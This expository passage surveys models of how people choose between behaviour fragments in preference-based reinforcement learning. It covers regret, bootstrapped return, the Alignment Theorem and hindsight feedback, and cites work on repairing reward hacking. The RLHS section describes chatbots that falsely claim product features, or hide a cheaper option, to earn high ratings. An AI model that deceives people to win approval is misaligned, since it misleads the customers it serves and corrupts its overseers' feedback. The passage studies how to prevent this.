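With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the predicted probability that people choose the first fragment is the probability that the policy takes that fragment's actions, divided by the sum of that probability and the corresponding one for the second fragment. In the corridor, the optimal policy with this bonus moves right with probabilities of 0.63, 0.79, 0.83 and 0.84 in cells 0 to 3. It takes the actions in 2-3-4 with a probability of about 0.69 and those in 2-1-0 with a probability of about 0.04, so the predicted probability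 that people choose 2-3-4 is 0.95. For the second pair, the prediction is 0.79.

These numbers differ from the 0.98 and 0.88 of the original regret model because the bonus changes the advantages. Flawless fragments also no longer tie, and 2-3-4 is now chosen over 0-1-2 with probability 0.58. The difference between the two models disappears as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

Because a policy's probabilities add up to one, the advantages it implies are always the optimal advantages of some reward function. Hejna and colleagues also prove that the method recovers the person's optimal policy when given unlimited choices that follow the choice model.

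Many actions never appear in real datasets, and several policies can fit the same choices equally well, including some that favour unseen actions. To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected fragment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If a change to the policy raises both fragments' scores by the same amount, the ordinary loss stays the same. With $\lambda = 0.5$, only half of the rejected fragment's increase counts, so the loss falls. Training therefore encourages the policy to give more probability to actions in the data.

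### How well the direct method has worked

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. They collected behaviour from policies that succeeded about half the time and cut it into fragments of 64 steps. A program labelled pairs of fragments by their regret, which was estimated using an agent that had learned to succeed every time.

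The main competing method fitted a reward function under the partial return model and then trained a policy on it. When the policies received the simulator's exact readings, the direct method did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and comparisons between all the fragments, it did better on four and tied on one. With images and only one comparison for every two fragments, the two methods were about equal on most tasks. The direct method trained from images in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for the competing method.

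A program generated the labels from regret, which suited the direct method. But this did not necessarily hurt the other method, because fitting summed "rewards" to such labels yields an approximation of the advantages, which an agent can also use as a reward. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that the direct method is a simpler and faster way to use such labels.

The results with human choices were mixed. Hejna and colleagues used existing data on two simulated robots, a walker and a hopper, with 100 or 500 choices per dataset. They first trained a model to predict people's answers and used it to label many more pairs. They then compared the direct method with two methods that learn a reward first. The direct method was clearly best on one hopper dataset, scoring 109 against 89 and 87, and second on the other. It came within a point of the best on one walker dataset but was last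 by a wide margin on the other, scoring 48 against 77 and 72. The team thought this last result might be due to the labels, which came from one person following rules planned in advance.

Researchers have since adapted the loss to new problems. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version of it to learn safe policies from recorded data. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) applies it to choices from simulated users who want different things but share the same safety rules. The program learns a set of skills from these choices, and a second policy combines the skills to do a new task. Across six simulated environments, the agents earned 92 per cent of the reward of a method that was given the safety rules, with 2 per cent of the safety violations of one that did not use them. A version that learned rewards instead,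 from choices simulated with the partial return model, did about as well, with 93 per cent of the reward and 3 per cent of the violations.

Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, use the loss to improve robot policies that have already learned from a few demonstrations. They replace each log-probability with the log of the ratio between the new policy's probability and the original policy's, which keeps the new policy close to the original. A program labels the fragments by comparing camera images with expert demonstrations and measuring how much progress the robot makes from the start of a fragment to its end. This measure is the negated deterministic regret with progress in place of value and no rewards within the fragment. Luu and colleagues report better results than with standard supervised fine-tuning.

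Neither Lin and Brown nor Luu and colleagues collected choices from people. Their results show that the loss is useful when a program can supply suitable labels, but are not evidence that people judge by regret.

### What the rater has to know

The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues compare this to the common assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate a task optimally or nearly so. Recognising good behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it, but a chess novice may mistake a good queen sacrifice for a blunder.

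To follow the model exactly, a person also has to know how bad each mistake is. In the corridor, they would have to notice that moving left wastes two steps from cell 1 but only one from cell 0, where the agent stays in place. They also have to discount the future as the program assumes. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation because a discount factor would be hard to explain to a rater. Knox and colleagues cite psychology and economics research showing that people do not usually discount by a constant factor per step.

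Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know the optimal policy, in which case they cannot meaningfully estimate regret. They propose a score that only requires people to estimate how well the agent they are watching will do if it carries on as before. A person can then prefer an agent that is heading towards the goal without knowing the best route there.

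## The view that people judge where a fragment leads

Someone watching a chess game may prefer a stretch of play in which their side captures the opponent's queen, even if all they care about is winning. Marklund and Van Roy explain this choice by what the person expects to happen after the fragment ends. In their model, people add up the rewards they see and then add the total reward they expect from the last state onward:

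$$g_{r,V}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

This score is the bootstrapped return, and the logit model turns it into the probability of a choice. For someone who only wants to win, capturing the queen has a reward of 0, but it raises the score because the person thinks a win is more likely once the opponent has no queen.

The function $V$ expresses the person's beliefs, which can be wrong. The model can still describe the choices of a novice who may overrate the queen. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid and receives a small penalty for each step. One fragment takes the robot a single step to the left edge, and the other takes it two steps towards the treasure. The partial return model favours the single step because its total penalty is smaller. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will probably choose the other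 fragment. But someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may choose the single step because they think it brings the robot closer to the treasure.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of choosing between two cars, which may depend on how well each will age. They describe the bootstrapped return as a plausible model of such choices, but do not claim that people actually follow it.

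Knox and colleagues had already tried a narrower version, in which $V$ is always the optimal value under the candidate reward function. They thought raters might well ignore how good the starting position was, as this version does. In their tests of reward learning, the regret model did as well as this version or better. Those tests do not settle the case for the wider model, because they did not allow for a person whose value estimates are wrong.

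### Fitting rewards and values together

The program's input doesn't include the person's beliefs, so it fits $V$ to the choices along with $r$. For the corridor, it fits eight rewards and one value for each of the five cells. For a larger task, a neural network can output both. The program minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before.

Treating the values as unknown numbers avoids the regret model's repeated calculations, because the program only has to adjust $V$ until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. If $r$ and $V$ are tables, the score is a sum of table entries, so fitting it is again ordinary logistic regression.

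The program can separate rewards from values by using pairs of fragments that end in the same state. For example, 2-1-2 and 0-1-2 both end in cell 2, so the value of that cell cancels and only the rewards can affect the choice. If people choose each fragment half the time, the two fragments have the same total reward.

Suppose comparisons of this kind have shown that moving left from cell 1 has the same reward as moving right. The program can then compare 2-1-0 with 2-1-2, and any preference between them must come from the values of cells 0 and 2. Someone who understands the corridor gives these cells values of −4 and −2, and chooses 2-1-0 with probability 0.12. Someone who believes that moving left from cell 0 leads straight to the goal gives them values of −1 and −2, and chooses 2-1-0 with probability 0.73. The program can explain the disagreement by fitting a different $V$ for each person,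 and learn the same rewards from both.

The program also needs some fragments in which the agent stays at the goal. If every fragment ends when the agent arrives, the reward for the last step and the value of the goal always appear together, so the program cannot estimate them separately from people's choices.

### Where the three models part

Suppose you know how the corridor works, so your values match the optimal ones. In the first pair, 2-3-4 scores −2 + 0 = −2 and 2-1-0 scores −2 − 4 = −6. The lead of 4 gives 2-3-4 a probability of 0.98 of being chosen. In the second pair, 0-1-2 scores −2 − 2 = −4 and 3-2-3 scores −2 − 1 = −3, so the model predicts that you choose 0-1-2 with a probability of 0.27. The table also compares the two flawless fragments, 2-3-4 and 0-1-2.

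| Probability of choosing | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-3-4 over 2-1-0 (pair one) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0-1-2 over 3-2-3 (pair two) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 2-3-4 over 0-1-2 (both flawless) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The regret and bootstrapped return models disagree because only the regret model subtracts the value of the first state. This is the only difference between their scores when each action has only one possible outcome and the person's values are optimal. Both fragments in pair one start in cell 2, so subtracting its value doesn't change the comparison. In pair two, the first agent starts in a cell worth −4 and the second in a cell worth −1. Subtracting these values raises the first score from −4 to 0 and the second from −3 to −2, which puts the first agent ahead. The bootstrapped return model ranks the second agent higher because it doesn't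 correct for that agent's better starting cell.

A person could reasonably judge either way. You probably chose 0-1-2 if you asked yourself which agent had acted better, but you may have chosen 3-2-3 if you asked which one you would rather have working for you at the end of the clip, because it will finish sooner. Choosing 3-2-3 need not teach the agent to waste steps, because a program that uses the bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to the high value of cell 3 without giving the detour any extra reward.

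Knox and colleagues describe a more general score that separately weights the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give the partial return, weights of −1, 1 and 1 give the negated deterministic regret, and weights of 0, 1 and 1 give the bootstrapped return with optimal values. Marklund and Van Roy also suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would let their model cover people who judge by deterministic regret.

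Luck affects both the bootstrapped return and the partial return. In the lottery example, both models predict that almost everyone chooses the fragment with the winning ticket. The program can still learn the cost of a ticket and the value of a win from such choices, and an agent that knows the odds can then work out that buying a ticket is a bad bet.

### Judging the agent by its own future

Marklund and Van Roy don't specify how the person thinks the agent will act after the fragment ends. Assmus and colleagues, whose August 2026 paper does not cite them, arrive at a similar score by assuming that the person expects the agent to carry on as before. For a fragment with $L$ states and $L$ actions, their score is

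$$g(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1}\, r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\left[Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_L, a_L) + \xi\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the fragment, and $\xi$ is the error in the person's forecast, which can take any value between $-\nu$ and $\nu$. The last action is an argument of $Q$, so the score still includes that action's reward.

The choice of policy can greatly change the predicted probabilities. Suppose that both agents in the second corridor pair flip a coin at every step and happened to produce these fragments. Cell 2 is then worth −14 and cell 3 is worth −8. Without discounting or forecasting errors, 0-1-2 scores −16 and 3-2-3 scores −10. This lowers the probability of choosing 0-1-2 from 0.27 to 0.002, since being close to the goal matters more if the agent is bad at finding it.

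The algorithm in *SP3O* learns a policy without fitting a reward function. It collects several judgements of each pair and calculates how often each fragment wins. It then applies the inverse of the logistic function to estimate the difference between the scores, and uses that difference to change the probabilities of the agent's actions. The value in the formula describes how people judge, and the algorithm never estimates it separately.

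This approach gives a reason to avoid both very short and very long fragments. Suppose that people can watch $N$ steps of behaviour in each round of training. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the error in estimating how good the policy is (measured by this score) is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term grows with fragment length because people see fewer fragments. The second term shrinks because the forecast concerns a more distant future, which discounting makes less important. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best length increased with the number of steps people could watch, which is consistent with the formula.

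Assmus and colleagues also compared their method with three others based on choices between whole trajectories. On three simulated robots, it did best at the longest time horizon for at least one of the fragment lengths they tried. But a program gave all the answers, using the true rewards in the fragment and the rewards the agent later collected. It gave 50 answers for each pair, which would be a lot of work for human raters. The team then trained a language model to produce less toxic text, but a toxicity classifier judged each sentence by itself, so anticipated rewards played no part in that test. None of these experiments shows how people forecast what an agent will do.

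### From fragments to whole futures

A person compares short fragments, but the agent needs to know what the person wants over the whole course of its behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the person's preferences between fragments can reveal this if two axioms hold.

A lottery here is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of states and actions. The notation $\ell \succeq \ell'$ means the person likes lottery $\ell$ at least as much as $\ell'$, and $h \succeq_\partial h'$ means the same for two fragments.

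The first axiom is that some reward function $r$ expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. If $G_\gamma(\ell)$ is the expected total of the discounted rewards in lottery $\ell$, then

$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\left[G_\gamma(\ell) - G_\gamma(\ell')\right] \geq 0$$

The person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected total reward. An undiscounted total could be infinite, so the formula uses the difference between the discounted totals as the discount factor approaches 1. The person always prefers a lottery with a higher average reward per step. If the averages are equal, the preference depends on temporary gains and losses.

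The second axiom connects these preferences to the choices that a program can observe. It states that there is a policy $\pi$ and a set of transition probabilities $P$ for which

$$h \succeq_\partial h' \iff \ell_{\pi,P}(h) \succeq \ell_{\pi,P}(h')$$

where $\ell_{\pi,P}(h)$ is the lottery that starts with the fragment $h$ and continues according to $\pi$ and $P$. Together, $\pi$ and $P$ describe how the person imagines the future. The person prefers one fragment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it, including the fragment itself. Nothing in the axiom requires the imagined future to be realistic.

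By Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem, if both axioms hold, there is a pair $(r, V)$ whose bootstrapped returns rank fragments as the person does. For any such pair, $r$ also ranks lotteries as the person does. A program that finds a pair matching all the person's preferences between fragments can therefore discard $V$ and train an agent on $r$, even if the person had mistaken beliefs about the world.

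The proof of the first part starts with the average reward per step in the imagined future, $\bar r$. The relative reward is the amount by which a reward exceeds this average, and the relative value of a state is the expected sum of relative rewards from that state onward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \bar r, \qquad \tilde V(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[r(s_t,a_t) \mid s_0 = s\big] - \bar r\Big)$$

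In the corridor, suppose the agent stays at the goal forever with a reward of 0 per step, and the person imagines it always moving right. The average reward is 0, because the agent spends almost all of an infinite future at the goal. The relative rewards therefore equal the ordinary rewards, and the relative values equal the optimal values in the earlier table.

By the second axiom, comparing two fragments amounts to comparing the lotteries that follow from them. By the first, this depends on the difference between their expected total rewards. Both lotteries have the same average reward, so subtracting $\bar r$ from every reward doesn't change the difference, but it does make each total finite. Each total then splits at the end of the fragment:

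$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tilde r(s_t,a_t) + \tilde V(s_T)$$

This is a bootstrapped return, so the pair $(\tilde r, \tilde V)$ ranks fragments as the person does.

For the second part, Marklund and Van Roy must show that no other pair that ranks fragments the same way can give a misleading reward function. They compare fragments that end in one chosen state, so its value cancels. If all rewards are equal, there is nothing left to find out. Otherwise, they rescale the rewards so that the worst state-action pair gets 0 and the best gets 1.

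To place another state-action pair on this scale, they imagine a person comparing a long fragment that repeats it with an equally long one that mixes the best and worst pairs at random. If the repeated pair has a reward of 0.6 and the fragments are long enough, the person prefers the repeated pair to a mixture with 50 per cent best pairs, but prefers a mixture with 70 per cent to the repeated pair. The preference changes at 60 per cent, which gives the pair's reward.

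Any two reward functions that fit all the person's preferences between fragments can therefore differ only in scale and by a constant added to every reward. Neither difference affects the ranking of infinite futures, although adding a constant can change the ranking in tasks that end. Since $\tilde r$ differs from the person's reward function only by a constant, every reward function that fits ranks infinite futures correctly.

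The theorem assumes preferences over all sequences of states and actions, including impossible ones. The proof uses fragments that repeat "move right from cell 2" many times in a row, for example, although the agent leaves cell 2 after the first move. It is unclear how a person would judge such a fragment. The logit model makes shorter fragments more useful because the frequency of each choice indicates how far apart the scores are, so the program does not have to find the point where a preference changes.

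### What the person must believe about the future

The second axiom comes with the condition that, in the imagined future, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state does not depend on where the agent starts. Such a process has a unique stationary distribution. In practice, the person has to believe that what happens in a fragment makes only a temporary difference to where the agent ends up.

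Someone who imagines the corridor agent always moving left does not meet this condition. After 2-3-4, the agent stays at the goal forever and loses nothing more, but after 2-1-0 it bumps into the end of the corridor forever and loses 1 per step. The difference in total loss grows without limit, so no finite value for cell 0 can represent it. The condition also rules out someone who thinks a crash would permanently disable a robot while a safe robot keeps moving. This exclusion is awkward because people may care most about avoiding irreversible damage.

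The condition ensures that every imagined future has the same average reward. Without it, the amount subtracted to obtain the relative reward could vary from state to state, and ranking futures by relative reward might no longer match the person's ranking.

The second axiom also appears to exclude people who add up the rewards they see and ignore everything afterwards, for whom $V = 0$ in every state. Suppose a task has two states and one action, which earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. A fragment that moves from state 1 to state 2 scores 1. A fragment containing only state 1, with no action yet, scores 0, so this person prefers the first fragment. But the agent in the shorter fragment is about to collect the same reward of 1, and at worst it then moves to state 2. Its future should be at least as good, which contradicts the person's choice.

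Marklund and Van Roy solve this by adding a fictitious third state and a second action, both with a reward of 0. They then suppose that the person imagines the agent taking this action after every fragment and staying in the third state forever. The person therefore expects no reward after the fragment ends, which makes the value of every state 0. The second axiom then holds, so the theorem applies to the enlarged task. A corollary shows that the result still holds without the fictitious state and action.

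A program using the bootstrapped return can therefore also learn from people who follow the partial return model, by fitting the same value to every state. This is part of Marklund and Van Roy's wider argument that their model is more robust to mistakes about how people choose.

### Two simulated people with different beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy tested whether a program could learn the same goal from people with different beliefs. They used a five-by-five grid and two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. The reward was 1 in that corner and 0 everywhere else.

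Both simulated people believed the robot had a 90 per cent chance of getting closer to the goal at each step and otherwise stayed where it was. The first knew the robot could not pass through walls. The second believed the grid wrapped around, so that a robot leaving on one side would reappear on the other. The first therefore thought the bottom left corner was eight moves from the goal, which gave it a relative value of about −8.9. The second thought it was only two moves away, which gave it a relative value of about −2.2.

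Each fragment had a length of 3 and showed the robot moving at random from a random starting cell. Each simulated person chose between fragments using the logit model, with their own values in the bootstrapped return. The program then fitted a reward and a value for each cell. To measure the error, Marklund and Van Roy rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 and calculated their root mean squared difference from the true rewards.

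They first made the problem harder by removing all pairs that ended in the same cell. The program recovered the same reward function from both people, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1, which is a lot of data for 25 cells. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game, although they measured how well the agent played and did not need accurate rewards for every state.

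A program made every choice in place of human subjects, following the same model that the learning program used. The simulation therefore shows that the method can separate goals from beliefs when people follow the bootstrapped return model, but provides no evidence that they do follow it. The simulated beliefs also never changed. A real person watching thousands of fragments might eventually stop believing that the grid wrapped around, because the robot stayed in place whenever it tried to move through a wall. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are unsure how the world works and learn from the fragments they watch.

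The method also requires that the person can see, at least partly, whether the agent is achieving the person's goals. Marklund and Van Roy contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which learns only from a person's actions. The person may act on a mistaken belief, and the actions need not show whether the person got what they wanted. A choice between fragments can be more informative because the fragments include outcomes. Even so, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy caution that perfectly separating ends from means may be too difficult.

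In a second experiment, Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 and 8, and learning became much slower as the values grew. This may be because large values leave little room for reward to affect the choice. Under the logit model, if one fragment scores 8 higher than the other because of where it ends, the person chooses it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and a small difference in reward hardly changes that. The program then learns about the person's values from most answers, but very little about their goals.

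They then made every fragment end in the same cell. The values cancelled, as Knox and colleagues had said they would, and the program learned the rewards faster. The improvement was greatest when the person's values were large.

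## The view that the questions should change, not the model

The partial return, regret and bootstrapped return models are all meant to describe how people choose. A designer can instead start with a model that is easy to compute, then ask questions that people will answer in the way it assumes. Christiano and colleagues did some of this in 2017, when they told raters to judge only what happened in the clip. Designers can change what people see, so that expectations about the future no longer affect the answer, or teach people how to answer.

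### Fragments that end in the same state

Under the bootstrapped return model, the value of a shared last state $s_T$ cancels:

$$\left[\sum_{\sigma_1} r + V(s_T)\right] - \left[\sum_{\sigma_2} r + V(s_T)\right] = \sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r$$

A program that only adds up rewards therefore predicts the right probabilities for such pairs, even if the person's beliefs are wrong.

If people judge by regret, the fragments need to share their first state too. In the corridor, 1-2-3 and 3-2-3 both end in cell 3 and both total −2, but their regrets are 0 and 2. The fragments 2-3 and 2-1-2-3 share their first and last cells and differ only in the second's two extra steps. All three models give the direct move a 0.88 probability of being chosen.

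Pairs of clips that end in the same state are easy to find in a corridor, but two clips of a walking robot will hardly ever end with every joint in the same position and moving at the same speed. People also have to believe that the endings are equivalent. Someone who suspects that the robot damaged itself on the way will expect it to do worse afterwards, even if the simulator recorded identical states.

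### Whole trajectories

If both fragments run to the end of the task, people have no future to anticipate. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare whole trajectories partly for this reason. Their method starts with an engineer's flawed reward formula and learns a correction from choices. In one task, an agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and the original formula prioritizes saving money over the patient's health.

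A program made all the choices in their experiments, and they wanted it to choose as people would. They took from earlier research the view that regret describes human choices between fragments better than partial return does, but calculating regret in their tasks would have taken a huge amount of computation. They avoided this by using whole trajectories that start and end in the same state, so the program only had to add up the true rewards.

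The drawback is that credit assignment, working out which steps made a trajectory better or worse, becomes harder. An insulin trajectory lasts 5,760 steps, compared with 15 to 60 for the robot clips from 2017, and each answer indicates only which of two trajectories was better overall. The team suspects that this difficulty caused the noise in their results.

Starting from an existing formula probably helps, because the program has less to learn. If the formula ranks a pair correctly, the training procedure discourages changes to the rewards in either trajectory. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the procedure favours lowering the rewards in the rejected trajectory over raising them in the chosen one. The method matched or beat all its competitors on four simulated tasks. But no one watched the 5,760-step insulin-dosing trajectories, so the experiments do not show whether people could judge such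 long trajectories reliably.

### Showing people what happens next

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences of an AI system's behaviour and show them to the evaluator before asking for a judgement. They worry that the system can influence what people expect. For example, if a shopping chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, a customer may rate the conversation highly before the television arrives. Training on such ratings encourages more false claims.

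Let $EU(s)$ be the total discounted reward the customer can expect if the world is in state $s$. An immediate rating depends on the customer's beliefs about the state, $b$, while a rating after a simulation depends on the beliefs of a world model, $P^W$:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[EU(s)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s)\right]$$

The conversation can change $b$, but it cannot change $P^W$ if the designer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. The simulation may still be inaccurate, but the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by making the simulation more optimistic.

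No simulation can run forever, so some of the future remains unseen. For people who follow the logit model and compare two futures from the same starting point, Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters. If people see $N$ steps of the future, the difference between the two scores is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 if people see no future steps, 1.1 if they see 20, and 0.13 if they see 40. The formula covers the unseen steps but not mistakes in the simulated ones.

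In the main experiment, simulated customers who wanted a particular feature asked chatbots about three products and decided whether to buy one. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two shops had given better service. The team used 10,000 of these judgements to train smaller language models as chatbots. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature. Otherwise, its score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

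One chatbot averaged −0.71 after training on immediate judgements and 0.18 after training on judgements made with hindsight. When the chatbot's small underlying model simulated the outcomes instead, the average was 0.12, so even a rough simulation provided most of the benefit.

The team then recruited 200 people online to try chatbots trained in these two ways. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios and rated the service out of 5, first right after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether their product had the feature.

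| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who chose to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so they did not show that one chatbot was leading people into bad purchases. This is good evidence that hindsight changes people's judgements in this kind of task, although a language model made the judgements used for training. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the model always chose the same shop as most of the 30 people who compared the same two shops.

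Hindsight only helps with consequences that people see. In the main experiments, buyers learned about the product they had bought, but not about the others. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight presented a \$950 model as the only suitable one, although another suitable model cost \$770. The customer got adjustable racks but had no way of knowing they had overpaid.

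### Teaching people to follow the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to change how people choose. They argue that this could be useful even if researchers had a perfect model of human choices, because a different model might be easier to compute or need less data.

The participants watched a delivery van move around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, while each move lost 1 or 2 points depending on the road. Coins added a point and roadblocks subtracted one. The researchers taught everyone these rewards to check how well each choice model fitted the participants' choices. The learning program received only the choices.

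In the first experiment, the screen displayed either the partial return or the regret of each fragment, with no instruction to use it. The control group saw only the fragments.

In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. The partial return group learned to compare the "score so far" and to ignore whether the van might do better later. The regret group compared the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the optimal value of the last state. Comparing these scores ranks fragments by regret because both vans started in the same place and no move had a random outcome. In a follow-up, participants received the same training but then made choices in a space game with different rewards.

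The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to elicit judgments based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to elicit judgments based on regret. A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. One group in the follow-up answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people judge by deterministic regret and therefore take luck into account.

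The table shows how often people chose the fragment that the intended model scored higher. The last column shows how often the learned reward function led to near-optimal behaviour, compared with the control group.

| Intervention | Intended model | People (taught or prompted / control) | Matching choices, control | Matching choices, intervention | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
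| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
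| New question, with tunnels | Deterministic regret | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The fit improved significantly in six of the ten comparisons: both with displayed quantities, both with training in the same game, and the partial return versions of training for a new game and of changing the question. The logit versions of the models gave the same pattern. The question about which path to start with had the unintended effect of making the choices fit ordinary regret significantly better.

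Training in regret did not carry over to the space game, perhaps because it was tiring. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, and rated their ability to work out the quantity at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial return group. They also had less room to improve, because the control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

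Training people to use partial return made their choices fit the model better in the original game but led to worse learned rewards. The pairs contained too few fragments that ended early, and a program using partial return needs such fragments to tell whether a constant has been added to every reward. The results improved when the researchers added 50 simulated choices between a fragment that reached the destination early and one that did not finish. A better fit between people and the model is therefore not enough if the questions leave out information the program needs.

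These results come from small groups of people who understood the game. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the original training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first question experiment, mostly because they had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention. The exclusions were uneven, removing 9 of the 19 people trained in partial return but only 1 of the 11 trained in regret. The significance tests also treat choices as independent observations, although each person made about 50 of them, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

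A designer who does not know the true reward cannot show people partial returns or regrets, but can still change the question or train people in a different game whose rewards the designer has chosen. Training people in the same game is less practical because the researchers needed its true rewards to give feedback during practice, even though people made their final choices without help.

### Do trained answers still express a person's goals?

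If people are trained to choose the higher "score so far", their choices might reflect only the training and not what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people use their reward functions to choose, not the reward functions themselves.

This is possible because a formula such as partial return specifies how to combine rewards but not what the rewards are. One person might mind only how long the corridor takes, while another also dislikes moving left. Without training, both might choose 1-2-3 over 3-2-1, the first because it ends nearer the goal and the second partly because it avoids left moves. If both follow partial return, the first has no preference and the second still chooses 1-2-3, which makes the difference between their goals easier to see.

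The researchers also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people the game's rewards more thoroughly. If so, people's choices should have fitted both models better, but each intervention mainly improved the fit of the model it was meant to encourage. This is reasonable evidence that people learned a way of choosing. It does not show that training preserves people's own goals, because the researchers had assigned the goals. The space game is a slightly better test of this, since people applied partial return to rewards they had not practised with, although they had still been told what those rewards were.

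Outside games, people are not given points to add up. To judge a walking robot by partial return, a person has to decide whether a stumble is bad in itself or only because the robot may fall. The program is supposed to learn this distinction between rewards and values, so the method requires people to do part of the program's work.

People may also follow the instructions only partly. In the original game, people trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, while those trained in regret rated theirs at 6.3. Disagreement is harmless if people apply the rule anyway, because the program treats their answers as reports about partial return. But in the first question experiment, people's choices still seemed to depend on where the path led, whichever question they answered. A program that assumes partial return could count this influence as reward.

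Simply asking people which path they prefer does not avoid the problem, because they still have to decide what to base the preference on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers to different questions and fitting a separate model to each set. In the lottery example, answers based on partial return show that people would rather win than lose, while answers based on regret show that they think buying a ticket is a mistake. A program could learn more from both kinds of answer than from either alone.

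## What unlimited data reveals when the model is right

Suppose a person follows a choice model exactly and answers every question as often as the program asks. The program can then measure the probability of every choice, but several reward functions may still fit those probabilities. Knox and colleagues call a choice model identifiable if every reward function that fits such data has the same optimal policies as the person's own reward function. This has to hold for every task and fragment length, although all fragments within a dataset have the same length. The program is given the transition probabilities but has to infer the discount factor along with the reward function.

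### Why regret identifies the best actions

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. With unlimited data, a reward function minimises the loss only if it reproduces every choice probability. Under the regret model, people choose the fragment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each fragment half the time when the regrets are equal. The probabilities therefore determine how all fragments rank by regret, and any reward function that reproduces them must give the same ranking.

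The lowest possible regret is 0, and only fragments made entirely of optimal actions reach it. Every state has at least one optimal action, so such fragments always exist and rank highest. Each optimal action appears in at least one of them, because an agent can start in the relevant state, take that action and continue optimally. The program can therefore find exactly the optimal actions by listing the actions in the top-ranked fragments. This list is the same for the true and learned reward functions, so they have the same optimal policies.

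In the corridor, one-step fragments are enough, because the four moves to the right tie for first place.

The proof uses only which fragment people choose more than half the time, so it also covers people who never make mistakes and people whose mistakes do not follow the logistic function. But it guarantees only the right behaviour. In the corridor, the program still cannot determine whether the person wants to save time or dislikes moving left for its own sake, because both preferences can give the same advantages.

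### Three things partial return can leave open

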